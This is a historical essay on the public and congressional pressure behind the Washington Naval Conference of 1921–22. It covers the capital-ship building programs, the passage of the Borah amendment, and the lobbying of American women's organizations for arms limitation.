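# Disarmament movements and public pressure behind the Washington Naval Conference

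## The naval race and American politics in 1920 and 1921

Nine governments met in Washington from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 for the Conference on the Limitation of Armament, commonly called the Washington Naval Conference. It produced the first treaty in which the great powers accepted limits on their main fleets. By the time President Warren Harding sent the invitations in the summer of 1921, senators, women's organizations, churches, peace societies and newspapers had spent months pressing for an agreement to stop building battleships. Historians can debate how much that pressure explains the result, because the governments also had their own reasons to reach an agreement. The ships were extremely expensive, and an alliance between Britain and Japan was due for renewal.

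### Capital ships and the three building programs

Navies in 1921 measured their strength in capital ships, which were battleships and battlecruisers. Battleships had the heaviest guns and armor afloat, while battlecruisers had similar guns but less armor, for the sake of speed. The naval treaty of 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defined a future capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than eight inches. The largest in service, the British battlecruiser Hood, displaced 41,200 tons. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes considered capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of a whole navy because smaller vessels should stay in proportion to it. His argument appears in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the Senate's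 printing of the opening speeches and the American plan.

The American program dated from 1916, when Congress authorized ten battleships and six battlecruisers to build a navy second to none. By 1921 the yards had finished one of the sixteen, the Maryland. The other fifteen were at various stages of construction, some more than 80 percent complete, and the government had spent over $330 million on them.

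Japan's navy had wanted an "eight-eight" fleet since 1907, when its planners named the United States as the hypothetical enemy. The fleet would have eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, none more than eight years old. Keeping sixteen ships within that age limit would require two new ones every year. The Diet, Japan's parliament, approved the full plan in 1920. In March 1921, the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, denied that Japan was racing the Americans. In a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he calls the eight-eight figure "not necessarily irreducible" and offers to cooperate with any international conference on reducing arms.

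Britain came out of the war with a fleet nearly equal to all the other major fleets combined. The Admiralty's spokesman later told the Commons that Britain had disposed of nearly two and a half million tons of warships and had stopped building capital ships at the Armistice, while two other powers kept building (Hansard, 1922). By 1921 the Royal Navy had replaced its old two-power standard with a one-power standard, meaning equality with the next strongest navy, and even that was in doubt. In March the Cabinet reluctantly found money to begin four new battlecruisers. In May Leo Amery, the Admiralty's parliamentary secretary, said that the designs were not ready for tender and that building would take about three years from the signing of a contract (Hansard, 1921). In August he defended the four as replacements for obsolete ships and denied any "policy of competition or challenge" (Papers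 Past, *Britain's Navy*).

The ships and tonnages below come from the American plan of November 1921. The shares of revenue come from a March 1921 cable by the Sunday Express's Tokyo correspondent, which is also in Papers Past.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capital ships in hand | 15 under construction | 4, none yet begun | 7 under way, 8 more planned |
| Their tonnage when complete | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 (the 7 under way) |
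| Navy's share of government revenue | 10% | 6% | about one-third |

The cable gives its percentages as shares of "national income", which can only mean the state's revenue. Other sources support its figure for Japan. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), a blog post drawn from Dutch naval archives, puts the 1921–22 budget at 499 million yen for the navy and 273 million for the army. Together these made up 49 percent of all state spending, with the navy's share about 32 percent. The *Auckland Star*'s *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) likewise reported that the Diet had voted half the national revenue to armaments and attached a resolution about the growing difficulty of making a living. The American and British percentages come only from the cable.

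Cost figures are patchier. Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament* reports an estimate by Rear Admiral David Taylor, chief of the US Navy's Bureau of Construction and Repair, that the next fiscal year would require $119 million, up from $59 million. This appears to cover the bureau's own spending on ships, not the whole navy. Amery told the Commons that the Admiralty had an estimate for each of its new ships but would not publish it before accepting tenders. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, a collection of essays (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), reports that Admiral Jellicoe, whom London sent round the world in 1919 to survey the empire's naval needs, wanted sixteen capital ships for the Pacific, which would cost £14 million a year to run.

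The British government feared that the American program would leave the Royal Navy well behind. The eighteen capital ships that the United States eventually kept came to about 500,000 tons, and Britain's twenty-two to about 580,000. With the ships each country had in hand, the American total would rise to some 1.12 million tons against 750,000 for Britain, and most of the American increase would be in ships bigger than the Hood. Goldstein and Maurer note that the Admiralty itself projected that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out competition. Britain also owed American lenders a huge war debt. Prime Minister David Lloyd George told his defense committee that entering such a race would be the biggest decision since 1914, and perhaps bigger than the one made then. Winston Churchill thought avoiding a race with the Americans was the most important object of policy, yet he also wrote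 that Britain ought to announce about four capital ships a year for four or five years. By early 1921 the British government was preparing to build, although nobody in it seems to have wanted to.

### The Anglo-Japanese alliance

Britain and Japan formed an alliance in 1902 and renewed it in 1905 and 1911, for a term that ran out in 1921. The alliance gave Britain cheap security in the Pacific, with the Japanese navy taking the place of the fleet that Jellicoe wanted but the Treasury could not afford.

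Nakatani (2021) observes in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* that the US and Japanese navies each regarded the other as the likeliest enemy. The Anglo-Japanese alliance therefore raised the possibility, however remote, that the United States would face both the British and Japanese navies. Hughes let the British know informally that he viewed renewal of the alliance in any form "with disquietude". The alliance would also upset the balance under any agreed limit on tonnage. At the ratio Hughes proposed in November, five American tons to five British and three Japanese, the United States would match Britain and exceed Japan, but the two allies together would have eight tons to its five.

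The British were themselves divided over their alliance with Japan. In February 1921 the Foreign Office judged that Japan sought hegemony in the Far East, and that Britain would have no evident need of the alliance if it could count on active American cooperation. Because it could not, the Foreign Office advised keeping the alliance for the time being while cultivating Washington. When the dominion prime ministers met in London that summer for the Imperial Conference, the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, defended the alliance as a restraint on Japanese ambitions. Arthur Balfour warned that ending it might turn a faithful friend into a formidable enemy while Britain was unprepared. Jan Smuts of South Africa thought the empire's only safe course was one it could follow with America. Nearly all of them would be satisfied by an arrangement that replaced the alliance without insulting Japan, so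 part of the explanation for the conference lies in diplomacy that owed little to American petitions.

### The Senate, the League and Harding

The American argument over warships grew out of the argument over the League of Nations. The Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and with it membership of the League that President Woodrow Wilson had designed. The League's first assembly, which met in November 1920, treated the reduction of armaments as a priority, but Britain and many other members held that armaments could not be reduced until every nation joined. Because the United States would not join, Americans who wanted fewer warships needed another route. In December 1920 Senator William Borah of Idaho, a determined opponent of the League, proposed a direct agreement with Britain and Japan. Later that month Wilson's own navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, whose department had finished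 nearly 200 warships in the latest fiscal year, urged the president-elect to call a conference on arms spending.

Harding won the election of November 1920 with the largest popular-vote majority in American history up to then, and his victory brought Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. He had campaigned on a return to "normalcy" after the war. But according to a history in the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, many people thought Harding a lightweight, and the Republicans were still divided by the fight over the League of Nations. He could expect trouble from his own party whether he moved toward the League or away from it. Arms were one of the few international issues he might act on without reopening that quarrel.

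Harding openly took both sides on the navy. In his April 1921 message to Congress, he offered to work with other nations toward disarmament, by which he meant a reduction, but refused to have the United States disarm alone. There is weaker evidence that he wanted to build first and negotiate later. In January the British ambassador, Sir Auckland Geddes, had sent home a newspaper article that he suspected reflected Harding's views. It predicted that American naval power would pass Britain's within three years and advised waiting until then to negotiate. In November Harding told the conference that Americans "frankly want less of armament and none of war." These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because the United States could use its half-built battleships as bargaining chips. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the American program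 was a "big stick" because other countries wanted it limited.

Weariness with war and with paying for it lay behind the politics. On the day before the conference opened, Harding dedicated the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier at Arlington, and the next morning he spoke of the world's millions "who pay in peace and die in war". Hughes warned the delegates of uprisings by peoples who could no longer bear the cost.

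### What the conference produced

The conference produced three main treaties. In the Five-Power Treaty, the United States and the British Empire each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest navies. With a few exceptions, the signatories agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years, and after that none above 35,000 tons or with guns above sixteen inches. Japan's planners had held out for 70 percent of American strength but accepted 60 percent, and in return Britain and the United States agreed with Japan to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The Four-Power Treaty, among the United States, Britain, Japan and France, promised respect for one another's Pacific islands and ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the other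 eight governments at the conference pledged to China that they would seek no new exclusive rights there. Article VII of the naval treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, although the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* lists them among the ships left unrestricted. The treaty set no total limit on smaller vessels such as cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above eight inches.

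Earlier efforts had achieved much less. In 1817, Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes to one or two small vessels per lake. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 discussed armaments in general and, as Hughes reminded his audience, ended with resolutions that governments should study the question.

### Disarmament and arms limitation

People in 1921 called almost any of this "disarmament", which caused confusion then and since. Gerard (1974), in *Weapons Innovations and Arms Control*, finds the word used to mean abolishing weapons, reducing them, or merely not adding to them. He adopts the definitions of the historian Merze Tate, in which limitation is abstaining from an increase, reduction is a general and simultaneous cut, and disarmament is cutting arms to the lowest point consistent with domestic safety. Disarmament in this sense still leaves a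 country enough arms to repel an invasion.

The official aim at Washington was arms limitation in a slightly wider sense than Tate's, an agreed ceiling that might require scrapping ships. Hughes's opening plan would have scrapped 66 capital ships, built and building, by the count in The Spectator (1921). Contemporaries thought this drastic, but it would still have left the three main navies with a total of fifty capital ships. None of the governments proposed to abolish battleships, let alone navies. Outside the conference, people used "disarmament" more broadly. A pacifist who wanted no warships and a taxpayer who wanted a smaller naval bill could both demand it, and in the winter of 1920–21 both could support the same resolution in the Senate.

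## How the Borah resolution got through Congress

Senator Borah introduced his proposal in December 1920 as a joint resolution, which becomes law if both houses pass it and the President signs it. As the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson summarized it, the United States, Britain and Japan would agree to cut naval construction by 50 percent for five years. The version that President Harding signed on 12 July 1921 specified no percentage and was the last section of the naval appropriation act. Over those seven months, Republicans in Congress first kept the proposal out of the naval appropriation bill, then tried to replace it with a milder text, and finally voted for it almost unanimously.

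### The proposal and the price of the ships

Japan agreed with the sentiment behind the League's disarmament efforts, the Crimson wrote, but would not bind itself while the United States, outside the League, was proposing to double its naval appropriations. Since the League could not restrain the Americans, it could not restrain the Japanese either. Borah's resolution avoided this problem by going straight to the three countries that were building large fleets, an approach the Crimson summarized as "League or no League, we are ready to do business."

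The House Committee on Naval Affairs held hearings that winter on disarmament and the building program, listed in the Naval War College Archives' *Hearings Before the Committee on Naval Affairs, House of Representatives* (1921). Navy Secretary Daniels had already warned the committee against a "naval holiday", an agreed pause in building. According to a hostile account in the Crimson, he called a five-year check on construction a "blunder worse than a crime" and wanted some $600 million for the navy. He also urged Harding that month to call a conference, so he apparently objected more to a halt in building than to talks.

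On 27 January 1921 Borah told the Senate that the country could either seek an international agreement or build a navy able to beat any possible group of enemies, according to a cable in the New Zealand Times' *Disarmament* (1921). Completing the building program's capital ships alone would cost $640 million, which he thought prohibitive. Before spending the money, he wanted to settle what sort of navy America needed, especially which types of ship. This was good tactics, because senators who did not care about disarmament could also ask whether battleships were still worth buying. It also gave Borah a case for delay that did not depend on British or Japanese agreement.

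Borah added that he believed the masses in all three countries favored giving up competitive building. This was hopeful, at least for Japan. The same issue of the New Zealand Times carried a report from Tokyo that most members of the opposition party considered a resolution to restrict armaments idealistic and impracticable. The Japanese newspaper behind the report thought permanent peace was hard to count on, citing the American failure to join the League. Harding, then president-elect, had just written in a naval journal that he would like to reduce armaments, but that the navy "guarantees us against invasion" and the country had to maintain it for as long as it needed defending.

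### Defeats in April and May

The old Congress ended on 4 March without passing a naval appropriation bill for the coming year, and Borah's resolution lapsed with it. When the new House took up a naval bill in April, opponents of the building program proposed withholding the money for the 1916 ships until Harding called a disarmament conference. On 28 April the House defeated the proposal by a large majority, along with every other disarmament proposal, and passed the bill by 217 votes to 15. The bill provided $396 million, according to the Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921).

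Frank Mondell of Wyoming, the Republican leader in the House, told members he was giving Harding's views. He argued that the United States should not move toward disarmament until it was certain that other countries would not misunderstand its motives, and that the effort might fail without extreme care. The argument had some merit, since Harding would have less to bargain with if Congress halted work on the half-built battleships in advance. But Mondell did not say when the United States would be ready to act, and a president who meant to do nothing could have made the same argument.

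A week later, on 4 May, the Senate's naval committee rejected Borah's proposal to authorize an invitation to Britain and Japan, "guided by the expressed wishes" of Harding. The only account of this step comes from a history blog, JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021), which also quotes an assurance to the White House that the House would not embarrass the President by pressing disarmament legislation. Given Harding's message to Congress in April, he evidently objected in these weeks to Congress choosing the time and terms of a conference, not to the conference itself.

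Borah still had the Senate floor, where members could talk for almost as long as they liked. He and William King, a Democrat from Utah, led an attack on the naval bill and won over several other senators. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Vote Blocked* (1921) reported that by 16 May the Senate had not voted on a single provision. Borah mockingly complimented British seamanship, saying that the American navy apparently needed 20,000 more men than the British navy, even though Britain had possessions around the world.

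Borah's obstruction did not win him a smaller navy. On 24 May the Senate voted 45 to 23 to keep 120,000 men in the service, 20,000 more than the House had allowed. *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (JFK+50, 2021), which draws on the New York Tribune, puts the Senate's bill at nearly $500 million, about $100 million above the House's. Irvine Lenroot, a Wisconsin Republican, estimated that the extra men alone would cost $25 million to $30 million.

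### The Senate vote and the text

On 25 May, one day after that victory for the larger navy, the Senate added Borah's proposal to the same bill by 74 votes to none. It became section 9 of U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service* (1921), under which the President "is authorized and requested to invite the Governments of Great Britain and ..." to a conference. The delegates would have "the duty of promptly entering into an understanding or agreement" to reduce the three countries' naval spending and building programs. Each country was to cut "substantially" every year for five years, but the conference would settle the size and terms of the cuts. The governments would then have to approve the agreement.

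Borah's 50 percent had gone. A senator could now vote for the proposal without committing himself to the loss of any particular ship.

Attaching Borah's resolution to the naval appropriation bill greatly improved its chances. A committee could leave a joint resolution unreported until the Congress ended, without consequence. But if Congress failed to pass the naval bill, the fleet would have no lawful money for pay, fuel or food when the new fiscal year began on 1 July. Harding could not strike out the amendment and sign the rest, because a president must sign or veto a bill as a whole. Once the Senate had added the amendment, the two chambers also had to agree on a common text, so House members would have to accept the proposal, reject it openly or propose something better.

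The amendment was nevertheless much weaker than the one the House had defeated in April, which would have withheld money for the ships until Harding acted. Borah's provided the money whether or not he acted, so Harding could legally have signed the bill and called no conference. Wilson had already ignored a similar request. The naval act of 1916, which launched the building program, asked the President to invite the great powers to a disarmament conference no later than the end of the European war, and he never called one. The Constitution leaves negotiation with foreign governments to the President, so Congress could hardly have gone further than a request without a quarrel over his powers. The amendment's added effect was political, because it put the Senate unanimously on record in favor of a particular conference with specific countries.

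British politicians noticed that the Senate vote was unanimous and that the resolution did not mention ships already under construction. In the House of Commons on 30 May, as Hansard (1921) records, Joseph Kenworthy asked Lloyd George to halt spending on new warships until the effect of the Senate's action was clear. Lloyd George replied that no invitation had arrived and that everything would depend on whether the Americans put the resolution into operation. Viscount Curzon, a backbencher and not the foreign secretary of that name, then asked whether it was true that no part of the resolution referred to ships under construction, and Lloyd George agreed that it was. The text did not exempt those ships either, and a reduction in "building programs" might have covered them. But the British government had no reason to assume that it did, and for the moment work on the fifteen American capital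 ships was continuing.

### The House substitute and Harding's letter

Republican leaders in the House responded with a text of their own. On 6 June the Committee on Foreign Affairs reported a joint resolution that concurred in Harding's declared purpose of calling an international conference to limit armaments. According to a Washington dispatch of that day, *Joint Resolution Reported to House Displaces Borah Amendment*, the House was about to send negotiators to settle the naval bill with the Senate, and the committee's chairman, Stephen Porter, wanted to give them the resolution as a statement of the House's attitude to the whole question.

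Porter's text was wider than Borah's because it named no countries and covered armaments in general, armies included. Borah's amendment would have Congress ask Harding for a conference, while Porter's text would have Congress applaud him for one he already intended to call, leaving the credit and the timing to the White House. Every Republican on the committee voted for Porter's text, and the Democrats voted against it or answered "present". The committee rejected an alternative from Henry Flood of Virginia, the senior Democrat, which set aside money for a conference and authorized and requested the President to invite all nations.

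By early June Congress was considering three proposals for a conference: one for three naval powers, one for whichever countries Harding chose and one for the whole world. A three-power meeting could deal quickly with battleships but could do nothing about the French army of 800,000 men, which Borah complained about later that year. A world conference would have resembled the League's discussions, which had made no progress.

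Harding ended the dispute over wording himself by writing to Mondell that he was "vastly more concerned" about a favorable attitude in Congress than about the form in which Congress expressed it. The *Auckland Star*'s *Armaments Limitation* (1921) printed the cable quoting the letter's main sentence. By then, mass meetings and a petition from the clergy had added to the pressure on Washington, and the Senate's vote had left House leaders defending a position that almost no senator shared. Harding's letter in effect allowed House Republicans to vote for Borah's text without opposing their President.

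The letter can be read as either a surrender or skillful management. Harding's spokesmen had opposed any action by Congress in April and May, so he had certainly changed his position. But the concession was only formal. He did not promise to invite only Britain and Japan or to aim for a yearly reduction for five years, and by asking for a friendly expression of opinion, he turned the amendment from an instruction into an endorsement.

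The House accepted the Borah amendment on 29 June. The cable in the Auckland Star gives the vote as 330 to 4, while later histories usually give 332 to 4. The amendment was one of many Senate changes that the House was working through, and members argued considerably more over some of the others. On the same day, they considered how much to spend on statements of each state's naval veterans, and the chairman of the naval committee got the sum cut from $50,000 to $25,000. That exchange takes up most of a column in the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the Sixty-Seventh Congress* (1921).

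### The law of 12 July

The amendment could not become law until Congress settled the rest of the bill. The Senate agreed to the negotiators' report on 6 July, but on 8 July the House was still rejecting a Senate provision about contracts with government yards. The same day, the State Department informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference. The amendment had named only two of these countries. Harding had therefore begun to act on Congress's request before he signed the bill on 12 July.

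The twenty-page act includes $90 million for warships that Congress had authorized earlier: $53 million for hulls and machinery, $33 million for armor and guns, and $4 million for submarines. The Navy could spend this money only on vessels already under construction. It could not use the money to start new ships, but the restriction did not slow work on the fifteen unfinished capital ships because the yards had begun all of them.

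If Borah's January figure of $640 million was right, finishing the capital ships at $90 million a year would take about seven years, even if all of the money went to them. Congress would therefore have to vote for the ships repeatedly, and each time somebody could attach a condition or lead another filibuster. This gave opponents of the program more power over it than anything in section 9 did. A foreign government weighing the American threat to outbuild it had to consider whether Congress would keep funding the ships, and events in the spring of 1921 had raised some doubt about that.

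### Borah's reasons

Borah set out his case at length in *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament* (Borah, 1921), in September 1921, two months before the conference. He argued first that business would not revive until taxes fell, that taxes could not fall until public spending did, and that spending could not fall without drastic cuts in armaments, which took most of the money. Savings in other departments would make little difference. He also argued that the victors had freed the Germans to put their energy into industry by taking away their army and navy, while the victors themselves went on paying for fleets.

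He was careless with some of the numbers. He wrote that the United States alone was spending as much on its army and navy as the entire amount claimed from Germany in reparations. The Allies had set that amount in May 1921 at 132 billion gold marks, more than $30 billion, and the naval bill the House passed in April was for $396 million. The comparison makes sense only if he meant what Germany owed each year.

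Borah's second argument was that the powers should disarm before trying to settle their disputes. William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, had declared that they must settle every question about the Pacific before they could consider disarmament. Borah answered that governments would always have differences, so settling them first would mean never disarming. He also thought that naval competition itself bred suspicion and hatred, and that after twenty years of intense rivalry between America and Japan "any sterile, promontory or irrelevant rock in the Pacific" might start a war. He expected governments that cut their fleets first to find their quarrels easier to settle, because nobody would be hinting at force during the talks.

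This argument was persuasive as a warning against delay, and it explains why Borah's amendment did not mention China, Pacific islands or the Anglo-Japanese alliance. It was less useful as a guide to negotiation, because the ships and the political questions were part of the same bargain. Japan accepted its lower ratio in return for the limit on Pacific fortifications.

The League also helps explain Borah's campaign. He was one of the "irreconcilables", the senators who had opposed the Treaty of Versailles in any form. Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, who led the Senate Republicans and chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had been prepared to accept the treaty with reservations. After it failed, the irreconcilables could be accused of wrecking one plan for peace without having another. A naval agreement with two named governments gave them a plan of their own. Because the proposal came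 from Borah and went through an appropriation bill, it also took some control of foreign policy away from Lodge and the new administration. Borah's public case rested on taxes and the danger of war, and we can only infer from his position and tactics that he wanted this result. But he did keep attacking the naval bill after his own party's committee and President had both turned him down.

Hiram Johnson of California, another irreconcilable, could also support the plan because it created no permanent body and no duty to defend anybody. Americans who wanted peace had been arguing about the use of force since before the war. *Frederick Libby and the American Peace Movement, 1921-1941* (Marabell, 1975), a dissertation on one of the movement's organizers, describes the dispute over the League to Enforce Peace, a society that proposed that member nations jointly use their armies against any member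 that went to war without first submitting its case to a tribunal. Many pacifists rejected military sanctions, and so, for different reasons, did senators who feared that the League of Nations would drag America into foreign wars. Borah's conference offended neither group, since the three governments would only agree to spend less. When the Washington conference also produced a political agreement on the Pacific, the Four-Power Treaty, Borah and Johnson both voted against it.

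### What the near-unanimous votes concealed

The votes on the Borah amendment look quite different from the others Congress cast on the same bill. Voteview lists the roll calls of late June and July under *67th Congress > House > Vote 56*, *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* and *67th Congress > House > Vote 60*.

| Date in 1921 | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | House | Pass the naval bill without any disarmament clause | 217 | 15 |
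| 24 May | Senate | Keep 120,000 men in the navy | 45 | 23 |
| 25 May | Senate | Add the Borah amendment | 74 | 0 |
| 29 June | House | Accept a new Bureau of Aeronautics | 201 | 123 |
| 29 June | House | Accept the Borah amendment | 330 or 332 | 4 |
| 6 July | Senate | Agree to the negotiators' report on the bill | 43 | 7 |
| 8 July | House | Accept the Senate's rule on government yards | 54 | 252 |

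Many members of Congress must have voted for both the larger navy and the conference. The Senate had 96 members, so at most 22 did not vote for the Borah amendment. At least 23 of the 45 senators who had supported a navy of 120,000 men on 24 May therefore voted for the amendment the next day. The House had passed the naval bill in April after defeating every disarmament proposal. By the same arithmetic, over a hundred of the members who voted for that bill also voted for Borah's proposal in June.

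Senators could support both the conference and the naval building program without contradicting themselves. One who wanted a great navy could vote for a conference because construction would continue in the meantime and strengthen the American bargaining position. One who wanted lower taxes could vote for it in the hope that the ships would never be finished. Opponents of the League could see the conference as a substitute for it, while supporters could see a possible first step back toward international cooperation. After Harding's letter, a Republican with no opinion on these questions could vote for it out of loyalty. Voting yes also carried very little risk, because the text specified no cut and the same bill funded the ships.

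For this reason, the 74 votes suggest that senators did not want to be seen opposing a conference, but they are poor evidence that the Senate wanted to scrap battleships. Harding could use or fear the public opinion behind that reluctance. The vote of 24 May, when something definite was at stake, probably better indicates how many senators would have cut the navy without an agreement: 23 of the 68 who voted.

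The disagreements returned once the details had to be settled. On the day of the House vote, Senator William Harris of Georgia presented a petition from the congregation of St. Paul's Church in Macon for a disarmament conference of the five great nations, two more than the amendment named. Harding's *White House Press Release Announcing Invitations to Attend the Washington Conference* announced formal invitations to Britain, Japan, France and Italy and added Pacific and Far Eastern questions to the agenda. In September, without naming Harding, Borah warned that any plan which made disarmament "a subordinate, or incidental proposition" would bring the taxpayers no relief.

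## What women's organizations did

Few senators wanted to go on record against a conference, probably in part because they could not yet tell how women would vote. The Nineteenth Amendment, ratified in August 1920, forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of sex. The Omaha Bee (1921) put the number of women with the vote at 27 million, about a million more than the number of men. That margin was probably wrong, because the 1920 census had found some two million more males than females. The suffragist Belle La Follette (1921) wrote in *National Woman's Party and war* that women "hold the balance of power" and were eager to use their votes to end war. In early 1921 nobody had evidence of whether women would vote together on armaments, so a congressman facing reelection in 1922 could not rule it out.

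Many of the 27 million women could not vote in practice. In February, sixty Black women from fourteen states came to the convention of the National Woman's Party, the militant suffrage organization led by Alice Paul, to ask it to seek a congressional investigation of how Southern states had kept Black women from the polls in 1920. According to *Alice Paul Pulls the Strings* (Kirchway, 1921), Paul was indifferent and the convention promptly defeated a resolution on their behalf. Politicians therefore had to worry mostly about the votes of white women.

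The suffrage campaign had also left behind local branches and experienced lobbyists. Its largest organization had become the National League of Women Voters, which claimed two million members after one year, although actual membership was probably nearer 100,000. The League's chairman, Maud Wood Park, also led the Women's Joint Congressional Committee, through which national women's organizations jointly lobbied for bills. Jus Suffragii (1921), the journal of the international suffrage movement, credited the committee's member organizations with ten million women. These organizations included the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, with about 345,000 members, and the National Council of Jewish Women. The ten million figure must have counted many women more than once, since a temperance worker could also belong to a women's club and a parents' association.

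The joint committee had a reputation as the "most powerful lobby in Washington", a phrase quoted in *Laura Puffer Morgan*, a profile of one of its board members. But Congress adjourned in March 1921 without passing any of the six bills the women had backed, and Jus Suffragii's correspondent wrote that the men had won the "first skirmish". The best known of the six, the Sheppard-Towner bill for the health of mothers and infants, became law that November.

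### The argument from taxes

On 11 January 1921 Harriet Connor Brown presented a chart of government spending to the House Committee on Military Affairs. She represented the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which had grown out of a wartime congress of women at The Hague and had Jane Addams, the Chicago social reformer, as its president. Brown described the spending as an "appropriation pie" that cost the average family $200 a year (Brown, 1921, *Testimony Before the Committee on Military Affairs, House of Representatives*). In her breakdown, 68 percent went to past wars, 20 percent to the army and navy, and 12 percent to everything else the government did.

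Disarmament could not have reduced most of the spending in this pie. Brown herself called veterans' pensions and medical care "debts of honor". The government's Bureau of Efficiency, which had compiled her figures, also counted just over $1 billion for wartime control of the railroads as a cost of past wars. This was nearly a quarter of the total and was due to disappear the following year. Brown had better evidence about future spending. The navy's estimates for the next year had risen 59 percent, to $696 million, and the army's had more than doubled. If Congress granted both, the two services would take 38 percent of the budget. Brown wanted Congress to cut military spending to practically nothing, or at least to the prewar level. House members rejected every disarmament proposal, but the naval bill they passed in April still fell far below the estimate, so they had their own reasons to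 economize.

The committee's chairman, Julius Kahn, objected that Japan was building eight battleships of 44,000 tons each. Brown replied that she would defend the country if Japan landed an army, but that going out on the ocean to fight was very different. She argued that when Japan saw the Americans building great dreadnoughts, it grew alarmed and built more of its own.

Other women's groups cited similar figures. Matilda Lindsay of the National Women's Trade Union League told the same committee that $50 of every $54 in federal tax per head went to past and future wars. Delegates to the League of Women Voters' convention in April cited a military share of 92.8 percent. That figure was based on 1920, which Brown had already warned was not a normal year. The delegates compared it with the tiny fraction of 1 percent that went to the federal bureaus for women and children, which tied disarmament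 to what many of them already wanted from government.

Jus Suffragii admitted that support for arms cuts in Congress came "chiefly" from the demand for lower taxes, so the women's influence is hard to separate from the taxpayers'. The women's organizations were distinctive in demanding arms cuts in the name of what they called the newly enfranchised half of the public.

### The Women's Committee for World Disarmament

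At the National Woman's Party convention in February, a minority of the resolutions committee proposed that the party work for immediate world disarmament. Harriet Browne of Iowa urged delegates to announce that they would try to defeat every congressman who refused to pledge to support disarmament, according to the newspaper report *Woman's Party Fight Forecast*. A New York delegate answered that women could not save the world from war until they had saved civilization.

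The convention chose a program confined to women's legal equality, and the party, which had the most experience of harassing politicians, stayed out of the disarmament campaign. Kirchway reports that Paul had arranged for a well-known pacifist to speak against the disarmament plan so that militarists would not be its only opponents. Her account is openly hostile to Paul, and the convention's leaders may have seen the maneuver differently.

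A separate organization, the Women's Committee for World Disarmament, was founded in March 1921 with Emma Wold as chair, according to Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Women's Committee for World Disarmament Collected Records*. Its purpose was to direct the public's political power upon the President and Congress, and it demanded an international disarmament conference and lower military appropriations. Congress could cut appropriations on its own, but a conference needed foreign governments to agree. The two demands could also conflict, because a president might call a conference and keep paying for warships as bargaining chips, as Harding did that summer.

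Wold later told Emily Balch, the Women's International League's secretary, that women had stepped in when "men felt the futility of doing anything", according to Women in Peace's *Emma Wold*. The timing partly supports her, because Borah's resolution had just lapsed with the old Congress and he had no vote to organize until the new one met in April.

The committee held mass meetings on Easter Sunday, 27 March, in Washington and fifteen states. Florence Kelley, who led the National Consumers' League, presided in Washington. The newspaper article *Harding Asked to Call Powers to Conference* reports that she described the meetings as a "spontaneous uprising of women" on their first Easter with power. Simultaneous meetings in fifteen states usually require planning, and the committee held these within weeks of its founding, which suggests that it could call on existing networks.

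The speakers agreed on a conference but not on what America should do if it failed. William Jennings Bryan, the three-time Democratic presidential candidate, telegraphed that he favored disarmament by agreement if possible and by American example if necessary. The American Federation of Labor's speaker opposed disarming while other nations were armed, and he or she wanted gradual reduction by general agreement. Borah promised never to leave the country insecure. Representative James Frear of Wisconsin warned that industries that depended on naval contracts would produce headlines about Japanese plans to seize Hawaii until the naval bill passed. The journalist Ida Clyde Clarke asked the men in charge, "What sort of a deal are you men trying to put over on us?"

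According to a cable in Papers Past, Borah told the meeting that five powers had spent $16.4 billion on their armies and navies in 1920, $2 billion more than over the fourteen years from 1900 to 1914. He can hardly have meant only the current cost of armies and fleets, because in Brown's figures the American army and navy together received $856 million for the fiscal year 1921.

### From the meeting hall to the White House

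The Washington meeting adopted a resolution asking President Harding to call a conference. Its officers took the resolution to the White House, which gave reporters a reason to ask how he had answered. The organizers learned from his answer what to press for next.

Harding's first answer came on 6 April, when he told a delegation from the Women's Peace Party that conditions abroad did not permit any move toward disarmament, according to a cable in Papers Past. The Women's Peace Party was the former name of the American section of the Women's International League.

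A week later Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the final campaign for suffrage, spoke to the League of Women Voters in Cleveland. She put aside her prepared talk on political parties and told an audience of about 2,000 that everybody applauded peace but did nothing about it. She did not care whether the remedy was the existing League of Nations or a Republican substitute. She said that because the Republicans were in power, people who wanted disarmament had a duty "to compel action at Washington". She called one vote worthless, but said the thousand in the hall could make Harding and the Senate understand that their constituents expected something. The convention unanimously called for a reduction in armaments and ordered a survey of opinion in every state to present to Congress.

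On Monday 18 April, two deputations visited Harding. The League of Women Voters, accompanied by prominent women from other organizations, asked for cooperation with other governments to reduce arms "at the earliest possible time". The Women's Committee followed with a petition for a conference. *No Reduction of Armaments*, a newspaper account of the visits, stresses Harding's refusal to act before a technical state of peace existed. The United States had not ratified the Treaty of Versailles and was still legally at war with Germany. But according to another cable in Papers Past, Harding added that he saw no objection to giving disarmament attention once peace came.

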